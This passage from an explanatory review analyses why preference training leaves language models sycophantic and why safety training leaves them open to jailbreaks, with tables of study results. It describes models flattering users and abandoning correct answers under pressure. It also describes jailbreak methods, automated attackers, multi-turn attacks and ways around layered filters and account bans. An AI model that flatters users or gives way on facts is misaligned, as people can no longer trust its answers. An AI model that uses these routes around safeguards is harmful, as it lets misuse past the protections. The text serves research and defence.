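The same rule can also reduce sycophancy: if people prefer corrections by the same margin, the rate falls from 20% to about 3%. The starting rate matters because preference training amplifies a tendency the model already has. With the original preference for agreement, a model that agrees only 1% of the time would reach 7%.

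A reward model that favours corrections on average can still make agreement more common. When rewards vary among the agreeing responses, the multiplier depends on the average of exp(reward ÷ β), which gives the highest rewards the most weight. Suppose every correction earns 0.6, while half the agreeing responses earn 1 and the other half earn 0. Agreeing responses then average only 0.5, but with β = 0.25 agreement still rises from 20% to about 39%.

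*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* found in experiments that agreement often received a higher reward, and that this shifted the models' behaviour. It proposes subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. This would remove the sycophancy that preference training adds, but not what the model had before.

### How much is there before preference training

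Yang and colleagues measured how sycophantic models already are when preference training begins. They ran all three kinds of test on three small open models whose developers had published the weights from every training stage. The stage just before preference training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses after each stage.

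| Test | Model | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way on facts | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Giving way on facts | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Giving way on facts | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Matching opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Matching opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
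| Matching opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Flattery and reassurance | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Flattery and reassurance | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Flattery and reassurance | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After supervised fine-tuning, every score was already at least 92% of its value after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The table also shows that the forms of sycophancy need separate tests, because all three models became less likely to give way on facts between pretraining and supervised fine-tuning but more likely to match users' opinions and flatter them.

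The pretraining scores are the least reliable, because models at that stage continue text instead of acting as assistants, and they produced more malformed answers. But other evidence suggests that models can accept false claims without seeking approval. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tested four leading models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, and found that they adopted false claims attributed to a credible outside source far more often than the same claims from the user. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference. A general habit of relying on whatever the prompt contains would explain both results, and a model could acquire that habit without any preference data.

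Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separates sycophantic answers from others, and checked that pushing the activations along it changed the model's behaviour. They then measured how strongly each dataset activated that direction. Examples from supervised fine-tuning and preference training scored about the same on average, but supervised fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for every model came from that stage.

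These measurements do not rule out a role for preferences. In all three models' preference data, the preferred answers scored higher on this direction than the rejected ones, and models learn from that difference during preference training. More capable AI models also wrote much of the supervised fine-tuning data. Those models had been through preference training, so their example answers may have passed on its effects.

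### What people reward when they choose

If human feedback teaches flattery, people should prefer agreeable responses even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta applied their grader to 41,783 items from three datasets of human choices. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

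| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in all three datasets the most common result was a tie in agreeableness. Much of the preference is for agreeing with valid claims, where agreeing is right. In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on competing models' answers, the preference was strongest for invalid moral claims. But in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, it was slightly reversed.

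A weak preference may still have a large effect, as the 62% example shows. Rewarding agreement can also cause problems when the user is right. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, "prefer accurate responses" and "prefer responses that agree" fit most of the choices equally well. The reward model's inductive bias then influences which rule it learns, and only examples in which the user is wrong can distinguish the two rules.

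Some of the pressure toward sycophancy comes from sources other than human choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge whose grading instructions emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness. The resulting model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played those values down. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question had the largest effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models with no further training.

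### Sycophancy from neutral examples

Preference training can also make a model sycophantic even when the preferred answers are no more agreeable than the rejected ones. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3 7B, one of the models that Yang and colleagues tested. Its developers trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO) on 260,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair labelled better and the other worse. For 125,000 of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the "better" answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the "worse" one.

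The larger Qwen model generally gives better answers than the smaller one, but it is also 22.5 times as likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Blank and colleagues measured this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study had answered correctly, and with 11 objections that ranged from "Are you sure?" to demands for an immediate correction. OLMo 3 abandoned correct answers 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. The rate was 35% when DPO used only the Qwen pairs, which label the larger model's answer as better, and 0.6% when the researchers swapped those labels.

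The pairs look harmless, and the model cannot have learned to give in to users by imitating examples of it. Only 4% of the pairs contain more than one exchange with the user, and only 11 pairs involve a user correcting a fact, none of which shows a model wrongly giving in. An AI judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time.

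Blank and colleagues explain the result by what DPO rewards. When one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels for an answer y is

ln(p_C(y) ÷ p_R(y)),

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the preferred and rejected models give to y. Training therefore pushes the student towards whatever is more typical of the preferred model, which can include behaviour that the training questions never bring out.

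If this explanation is right, the student's sycophancy should depend on the difference between its two teachers. Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models with other pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Six other methods that contrast better and worse answers raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase.

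### Two results for the same model

Both studies tested OLMo 3 before and after DPO. The rate at which the model gave way on facts rose from 12% to 32% in one study, but only from 60.5% to 63.8% in the other. The higher starting point left less room for an increase, but that alone does not explain the difference. The rise in the first study multiplied the odds of giving way by about 3.5, and the same multiplier would have raised 60.5% to about 84%.

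The tests applied different kinds of pressure. Blank and colleagues asked easy questions that every model got right, then raised short objections that named no alternative answer. Yang and colleagues asked open-ended questions about mathematics and medicine, then challenged the answers with increasingly elaborate rebuttals, including false justifications and citations. DPO may have made OLMo 3 more sensitive to simple objections without making it much more sensitive to apparent evidence. Nobody has run both tests under matched conditions, so this is only a possible explanation.

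The studies agree that Tülu 3 gave way slightly less often after its preference training. Its developers had used an AI judge to choose between answers from many models. When Blank and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 on answers from the two Qwen models, its sycophancy more than doubled. Preference training can therefore raise or lower sycophancy, depending on which models wrote the answers. This would help explain why Yang and colleagues found increases in some comparisons and decreases in others.

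Neither study directly tests Sharma and colleagues' claim about human preferences, because the preference labels for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 came from AI judges or from a rule based on which model was larger. The results show that sycophancy can arise without new human preference data, and that much of it can be in place before preference training. They do not show how much human feedback contributed to sycophancy in commercial chatbots, whose developers do not publish the model from each stage of training.

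### Why removing the worst examples fails

Blank and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy by deleting the preference pairs that seemed most responsible for it, but removing as many as 60,000 had little effect. The method compares the activations for the two answers in each pair and scores how closely the difference matches the change that DPO made to the model. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour. The sycophancy result suggests that the problem does not come from a few thousand bad examples that a developer could find and delete.

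They also used another method to select the 25,000 Qwen pairs that should encourage sycophancy most. Models trained on these pairs were at most slightly more sycophantic than models trained on 25,000 random pairs. The same method found a more harmful subset in Tulu 2.5, an older preference dataset built differently, so filtering may work on some data.

A model needed at least 75,000 randomly chosen Qwen pairs, about 29% of the whole dataset, to become as sycophantic as the finished DPO model. Blank and colleagues therefore conclude that removing over 70% of the dataset would leave sycophancy unchanged. They inferred this from training runs of different sizes, and the conclusion applies most clearly if the remaining pairs all come from the two Qwen models.

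The signal is therefore diffuse: many examples each contribute a little. Suppose every pair pushes the model towards giving way by 0.02 units, and a filter measures this push with a random error of about 1 unit. The filter's ranking is then almost random, so removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs is much like removing any 60,000. But averaging over 75,000 pairs shrinks the random error to about 0.004, small enough for the push of 0.02 to be clear. Training combines information from all the pairs, so it can pick up a pattern too weak to detect in any one of them.

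Deleting enough preference pairs to reduce sycophancy would also remove much of what the developer wanted the model to learn. As the number of pairs grew, sycophancy increased along nearly the same curve as the model's ability to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. More data of the same kind makes this failure worse, unlike a failure caused by missing data.

The developer can instead change which models write the answers. Blank and colleagues recommend using preferred and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic, for example by letting a judge choose from a large pool of models. Their evidence comes from student models with 7 to 8 billion weights and from one form of sycophancy, so the remedy might not reduce flattery or work as well in larger models.

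### Less sycophantic or only more stubborn

A repair can lower a sycophancy score by making the model ignore users even when they are right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tested this by including questions that a model had initially got wrong and suggesting the correct answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%, which makes Opus look far better. But when a credible source made the same suggestions, Sonnet adopted 98% of them and Opus only 27%, even though half were correct.

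Sycophancy and accepting corrections from reliable sources depend on some of the same weights. In the same paper, researchers set 1,000 weights to zero in each of two small models, choosing those that contributed most to sycophancy. The models gave way less often, even to kinds of pressure the researchers had not used to choose the weights, and their general abilities barely changed. However, they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers selected weights for responding to reliable sources instead, about a third were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples. Because the overlap is only partial, a more selective repair may be possible.

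Telling a model not to be sycophantic can backfire. In *SWAY* (2026), such an instruction made Llama agree with users more, while Claude Haiku and Claude Opus overcorrected and disagreed more than without it.

### Training on examples of disagreement

Wei and colleagues (2023) tried an early fix using synthetic data. They took questions with known answers and added invented users' opinions at random, so the opinions gave no clue to the correct answer. Fine-tuning on these examples made models less sycophantic on new prompts.

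In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on two versions of Google's Gemma 2 and compared it with their own. For theirs, they trained a probe to recognize sycophantic responses, used it to find the roughly 3% of neurons most closely linked to those responses, and fine-tuned only those neurons. The first three scores in the table are the percentage of answers that matched the user's opinion. The last measures agreement with delusional statements, and lower is better.

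| Model and training | Language technology | Politics | Philosophy | Delusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 91.3 | 50.2 | 90.4 | 2.90 |
| Gemma 2 2B, synthetic data | 49.3 | 49.1 | 79.7 | 3.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B, selected neurons | 50.0 | 79.6 | 50.2 | 3.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 98.6 | 74.2 | 98.7 | 3.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B, synthetic data | 98.6 | 74.6 | 98.7 | 3.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B, selected neurons | 83.4 | 86.1 | 60.8 | 3.43 |

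Neither repair generalized reliably. Synthetic data helped the smaller model on two of the opinion tests but did not help the larger one. Tuning selected neurons reduced agreement on language technology and philosophy but increased it on politics, by 29 points in the smaller model. Both methods made both models more likely to accept delusions. The scores near 50% are hard to interpret, because a model could get them by judging each question independently, answering at random or always choosing the same option.

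The smaller model also showed signs of needless disagreement after training on synthetic data. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it takes the user's side in a dispute with a friend, where zero is neutral and negative scores mean siding with the friend. Its score fell from −0.28 before the training to −1.82 after.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) measured needless disagreement more directly. In its test, a hesitant user suggested the right answer to 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. Models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy data accepted 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. Models trained with the paper's own method, which uses reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, accepted 64.8% to 79.6% and still resisted false suggestions, so reducing sycophancy does not have to make a model reject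 as many valid corrections as fine-tuning did.

### Training for consistent answers

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains the user's opinion. In Han and colleagues' version, the model answers a question that includes a wrong hint, and a frozen copy of the original model sees the question without the hint. For each token the model writes, training compares the two models' probabilities. If the model gives the suggested answer a probability of 0.6 and the copy gives it 0.1, their log probabilities differ by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.1), or about 1.8, and training reduces such differences. Han and colleagues also used the method to strengthen refusals of harmful requests.

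Across three models, the new method cut the share of answers that matched the wrong hint from 15.4% to 8.1%, while fine-tuning on answers written in advance cut it only to 11.2%. The hint accounted for just 1 to 3 points of what remained after the new method, so the models would have made most of those errors anyway. Accuracy on questions without hints hardly changed.

The test questions and much of the wording of the hints were new, but every question was multiple-choice and about facts, so the results don't show whether the method reduces flattery or opinion matching. Every hint in training and testing was wrong. A model that met this training objective perfectly would give the same answer with or without a hint, so it would also ignore a user who corrected its mistake.

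### Withdrawing an update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update had added a reward signal based on users' ratings.

An invented example using the odds rule shows how such a signal can increase sycophancy. Suppose the existing reward scores agreement 0.5 below correction, while user ratings score it 1 above. With β = 0.25 and a starting agreement rate of 20%, the existing reward alone reduces agreement to about 3%. An equal mixture of the two puts agreement 0.25 above correction and raises the rate to about 40%. User ratings can therefore outweigh a reward that normally suppresses sycophancy, even though that reward is still in use.

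Withdrawing the update removed every form of sycophancy it had added and could not make the model more argumentative than the previous version. But the sycophancy that existed before the update remained, and the next update could cause the same problem.

### Repairs found by automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, search for better training methods for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed methods, trained small open models and shared their results. For sycophancy, they worked on Qwen3.5-2B, which has 2 billion weights. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, extending Wei and colleagues' approach.

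The agents had to reduce several forms of sycophancy at once. Their score combined tests of factual answers, feedback on users' work and advice to people whom others had judged to be in the wrong. The score was the geometric mean of the share of possible improvement achieved on each test, so improvements of 40%, 40% and 0% would give a score of zero.

The best method also reduced sycophancy on a test the agents had never seen, in which users kept pressing a false assumption over several turns, and it worked on a larger model. When agents optimized for only one test, the gains did not generalize. The improvement was still far from complete. In runs that removed parts of the system to see which mattered, the reported sycophancy scores ranged from 17.1% to 29.4% of the possible improvement.

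Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly harmed general knowledge, arithmetic or the ability to follow instructions. None of these checks involves a user who correctly objects to an answer, so a model that had become too resistant to correction could pass all three.

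## Why safety training leaves jailbreaks

In a jailbreak, an adversary searches for inputs that safety training missed, whereas users who get sycophantic answers are usually not trying to make the model fail. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks and defences, represents a jailbreak as a transformation T that turns a harmful prompt x into a new prompt T(x) whose answer still serves the original harmful purpose.

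### One success is enough

An image generator that draws 1% of hands badly is still useful because nobody is looking for the prompts that produce those hands. But an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

If attempts are independent, an attacker needs about 3 ÷ p of them for a 95% chance of success, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, put the chance of breaking a model's safeguards against chemical misuse in one attempt at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. At those rates, a 95% chance would take about 210 attempts for Astra and 50 for Neon. Making a model ten times harder to break means ten times as many attempts,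 which may be a small obstacle when a program makes them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used an algorithm to send a model thousands of prompts until it gave instructions it had at first refused.

Real attempts are not independent. If the same 1% of prompts always succeed and the rest never do, repeating a failed one is useless. But attackers can learn from their failures. Han and colleagues tried a fixed set of jailbreaks on three open models with 4 to 20 billion weights, and the jailbreaks succeeded 32% to 38% of the time. They then used reinforcement learning to train another model to attack each of the three. These attacks succeeded for an average of 97% of held-out test requests, so the fixed set had greatly understated how easy the models were to break.

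The difference also appears in the training objective. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss L(x) over the training prompts. Protection against an adversary would require minimizing the average of

max L(T(x)),

where the maximum is over every transformation T that keeps the harmful purpose. Nobody can list all of these, so developers train on jailbreaks that people or programs have already found. The loss can be low on all of them and still be high somewhere else.

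### Competing aims and uneven coverage

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an influential early explanation of why safety training is incomplete, from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023). They argued that training a model to be helpful conflicts with training it to be harmless, and that safety training is narrower than the training that gives a model its capabilities. A model may therefore understand a kind of request that its safety examples never included.

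Either problem could produce the same failure. Suppose the log odds of a model answering a harmful request are the sum of +3 from training to follow instructions and −7 from safety training. The total is −4, so the model answers about 1.8% of the time. A prompt that appeals strongly to helpfulness might raise the +3 to +6, while a prompt unlike the safety examples might weaken the −7 to −4. Either change raises the total to −1, so the model answers 27% of the time.

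More safety data could fix poor coverage, but it would not by itself settle how a model should treat a request that has both harmful and legitimate uses. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, suggests that misuse may be easier to defend against when the requests involved have fewer benign uses, because refusing them disrupts legitimate work less often.

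Long conversations offer some evidence that safety training data has poor coverage. Xu and colleagues attribute the success of multi-turn attacks partly to safety datasets that consist mainly of short, single exchanges. Cisco's *proprietary problems*, which covers tests of 15 models, reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.19% of the time with a single message and 11.16% over several turns. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68%. However, three Amazon Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-message ones.

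### What a refusal can hide

Safety training may also change too little of the answer. According to Kapoor and colleagues' summary, Qi, Panda and colleagues (ICLR 2025) found that it mainly changes the first few tokens. A model that has learned to begin with a refusal may still be likely to produce harmful content if its answer begins any other way.

Suppose the probability of a harmful answer is the probability that the model opens without refusing, multiplied by the probability of harm after such an opening. Before safety training, this might be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If training lowers only the first number, the result might be 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, and the model looks safe. An attack that raises the first number to 0.5 then raises the probability of harm to 0.45. If training had also lowered the second number to 0.05, the same attack would raise the probability of harm to only 0.025.

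Kapoor and colleagues measured how much harmful output a model that refuses can still produce. They gave four small open models 100 harmful requests. When the models always chose the most likely next token, none of them produced a harmful answer. The researchers then followed up to two of the most likely tokens at each step for eight tokens, giving at most 256 openings per prompt. Another model judged which openings were harmful, and the researchers added up their probabilities. They repeated this with 18 known jailbreak templates applied to each request, and kept the highest total.

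| Model | Probability of harm, direct request | Highest with 18 templates | Requests for which any template worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.211 | 0.782 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | 76.7% |

All four models refused the direct requests, but the probability of harm was about 100 times higher for Mistral than for Llama. A test that records one answer per prompt would rate the models as equally safe. A low probability of harm on the original request also does not guarantee robustness. Mistral was the worst of the four on direct requests, but the Qwen models were worse than Mistral once the attack templates were applied.

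The estimated probability of harm covers only the first eight tokens of an answer and depends on the judge. To check it, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 answers for each of 540 combinations of request and template and had a different classifier label them. Prompts with a higher estimated probability tended to produce harmful answers more often, with rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.73 across the four models. The estimate is informative but far from exact, and it requires token probabilities that commercial services may not provide.

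### The same training, different weaknesses

If gaps in the data alone decided where a model is vulnerable, two models trained on the same data should have the same weaknesses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using models with 1 billion weights. They started from a public collection of pretraining runs covering 25 data recipes, each specifying the source texts and how to filter and mix them. Each recipe has three runs that differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data.

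Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For every prompt, they recorded how often a model failed to refuse, then calculated how closely these rates correlated between models. A correlation of 1 would mean the rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt. The last column shows how often a prompt that got past one model's safety training at least 90% of the time did the same with the other model.

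| What the two models share | Correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Repeating pretraining on the same data changed the weaknesses almost as much as switching to different data, and this held for all 25 recipes. The pretraining run also affected which of 91 attack templates worked best. Two models from the same run shared the same most effective template in 67% of pairs, compared with only 27% for models from different runs on the same data.

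Using the same random seed did not give models the same weaknesses. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more with identical starting weights and the same order of data. After safety training, the weaknesses of models from these reruns and the original had an average correlation of only 0.844 with one another. The two reruns used the same hardware and software, so small variations in how graphics processors calculate apparently led to different weaknesses.

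The models' weaknesses therefore depended on the particular weights that pretraining reached, and neither the data nor the architecture alone determines where they are. All the models with 1 billion weights had the same architecture, and models within a recipe also shared their data, training objective and safety examples. The second round of safety training barely changed the weaknesses, which suggests that much of their pattern is already in place when safety training begins.

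The data still affects how often models fail to refuse. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variation in this rate, although the uncertainty is wide (12% to 70%), and differences between pretraining runs on the same recipe accounted for another 32%. A developer may be able to make a model safer overall by choosing better data, yet still be unable to predict which jailbreaks will work.

Models also share many weaknesses. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 93% as often on a model trained on the same data in a separate run. Some jailbreaks even keep working on the next generation of a commercial model. FAR.AI, a safety research organization, reports in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

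Part of the overlap exists because some templates work on nearly every model and some requests are easy to refuse. When Chang and colleagues removed these general effects from a subset of the prompts, the gap in correlation between same-run models and models that share only a recipe grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

The study's main limitation is the size of its models. The automatic judge also missed many refusals, and correcting for this lowered the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. But the judge's errors do not explain the main finding, because models from the same run also agreed more closely when two of the researchers labelled answers from four models by hand.

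### The older debate over adversarial images

Researchers had already debated whether data or models are to blame for adversarial images, which are pictures with changes too small for people to notice that make an image classifier give the wrong label. Some saw them as flaws caused by too little data or by the geometry of inputs with many dimensions.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) instead attributed adversarial examples to predictive features of the data. Photographs contain patterns that people do not notice but that help predict the right label, and training for accuracy rewards a classifier for using them. In one experiment, the researchers altered pictures so that these patterns matched another class, then changed the labels to that class. The pictures looked mislabelled to a person, but a new classifier trained on them did well above chance on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

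If this theory is right, separately trained models should share weaknesses, because they learn from the same patterns. Jailbreaks fit that prediction to some extent. When Xu and colleagues developed attacks against one language model and tried them on others, between 4% and 43% succeeded, depending on the type of attack. The correlation of 0.779 between models with different data recipes could also come partly from patterns that occur in any large collection of text.

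Predictive features in the data cannot by themselves explain why identical data led to different weaknesses. The two findings could both hold if the data contains more usable patterns than any one network uses, and networks from different pretraining runs learn to use somewhat different selections. Chang and colleagues did not test this. The comparison with images also has limits, because a jailbreak usually changes the prompt visibly, and the right response depends on a request's purpose as well as its wording.

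### How far targeted training carries over

Han and colleagues' consistency training shows that a small dataset can have a large effect. They trained the three models to respond to jailbreak versions of 100 harmful requests as the original models would respond to the plain versions, which those models normally refuse. The method also reduced sycophancy.

On jailbreaks of 100 other requests, the success rate fell from 32%, 38% and 36% to 0%, 0% and 1% for the three models. Han and colleagues also trained a new attacker against each repaired model, and these attackers succeeded for only about 1% of held-out requests. The models had therefore learned to refuse more than the 100 requests in their training data. The advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is less clear, because the paper gives conflicting figures for how often attackers broke the fine-tuned models.

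The fine-tuning reduced one model, gpt-oss-20b, to single-digit scores on three tests of general ability, while consistency training preserved much more of its performance. A model that refuses or fails at most tasks can look robust to jailbreaks, so a test of safety training needs to include ordinary questions.

Some attacks may still work despite these results. Zero successes in 100 independent trials do not rule out a 3% success rate, because a jailbreak with that rate would fail all 100 about 5% of the time. Both sets of requests came from the same benchmark, and the attackers trained for a limited time. The method also depends on the original model refusing the plain request.

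Xu and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks, applying 13 published methods to ten models. The models were released from 2023 to 2025 and are now old. For each model, the table gives the average attack success rate across the methods and the rate for the most effective method.

| Model | Year | Average | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 59.2% | 95.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 2023 | 61.9% | 91.0% |
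| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | 56.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 41.6% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 61.6% | 99.0% |
| o1-mini | 2024 | 16.8% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 2025 | 35.1% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 23.6% | 64.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 23.2% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2025 | 61.8% | 95.0% |

Progress against one attack did not always carry over to others. The method that succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo 95% of the time never worked on o1-mini, Qwen2.5-Max or Gemini 2.0 Flash, and worked only 5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But for each of these four models, at least one other attack succeeded 64% of the time or more. Newer models were not always safer, since Qwen3 235B did slightly worse on average than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

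The developers had made many changes at once, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of safety training. Xu and colleagues came closer to isolating it by testing CircuitBreaker, a fine-tuning defence from 2024, on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The defence reduced attack success rates by between 23% and 100%, and its effect on the same attack could differ greatly between the two models. It cut one method's success rate by 97% on Llama but only 23% on Mistral, and another's by 29% on Llama and 80% on Mistral. Targeted training transfers to many attacks, but how well depends on both the attack and the model.

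### How much harder models have become to break

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests. It tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. The experts broke the earlier system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute had still found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested by December 2025.

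That increase does not apply to all models or all kinds of misuse. The institute did not name the two systems, so part of the difference could be due to their developers rather than their dates. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads the institute's attack team, compares five hours of effort for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

More capable models are not necessarily harder to break. In data from a public competition, models' scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort developers put into defences. By contrast, models generally get better at counting objects in pictures as their overall ability improves.

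Later results show both stronger defences and continued failures. In May 2026, The Star reported that the institute's team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but put the cost for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at under $300 each.

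A model can still be jailbroken even when a universal jailbreak is expensive. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 a month before FAR.AI's results. A jailbreak that works for a few requests is less serious than one that works for nearly all of them. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed grading jailbreaks by the capabilities they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to use.

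### Whether layers of protection are enough

One reply is that the model doesn't have to resist every jailbreak, because the developer can also filter its inputs and outputs, monitor conversations, ban accounts and quickly block new jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the progress it measured to such safeguards as well as to better safety training.

Layers of defense help most when they fail on different inputs. If a jailbreak gets past the model 1% of the time and a filter independently misses 5% of the harmful answers, only 0.05% of attempts succeed. An attacker would then need about 6,000 attempts for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 300 without the filter. But if the prompts that get past the model also tend to produce answers the filter misses, the combined rate could stay close to 1%.

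Xu and colleagues' tests show both situations. A filter that examines the model's internal activity stopped at least 96% of otherwise successful attacks for 11 of the 13 methods, but only 20% to 49% for the other two. CircuitBreaker stopped 78% to 86% of attacks from one of those two, so combining it with the filter should help there. Against the other, which uses long conversations, CircuitBreaker stopped 63% on Mistral but only 24% on Llama. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons consistently found no single best defence, so it tests combinations.

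Banning accounts limits the number of attempts, but it is useful only if new accounts are hard to get. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of failing and getting the account banned. An attacker who keeps trying until one of these happens has a 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%, chance of success per account. With 31 accounts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 95%.

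Added layers also have weaknesses that an adversary can search for. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Many monitors cover only certain subjects, such as biological weapons, and leave others less protected. If a developer publishes a model's weights, users can turn off the filters and cheaply train away its refusals. The developer cannot fix copies that users have already downloaded.

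The institute still sees value in imperfect safeguards because they can delay misuse. Building a model with a given capability gets cheaper over time, so less protected models will eventually have the dangerous capabilities of today's leading ones. Strong protection on the leading models gives governments and others time to prepare before those capabilities become cheap and widely available. The institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer".

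## How to tell a data gap from a limit of the learner

When a failure persists after a round of targeted training, the developer must choose between collecting more examples and changing the model or how it learns. Eight tests can help. Each changes one thing and holds the rest as steady as possible, and each can mislead when used alone.

### Adding data and fitting a curve

The most direct test is to add targeted examples in growing amounts while keeping the model, the training procedure, the kind of example and the test questions the same. A common way to summarize the results is the formula

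error = floor + a·n^(−b),

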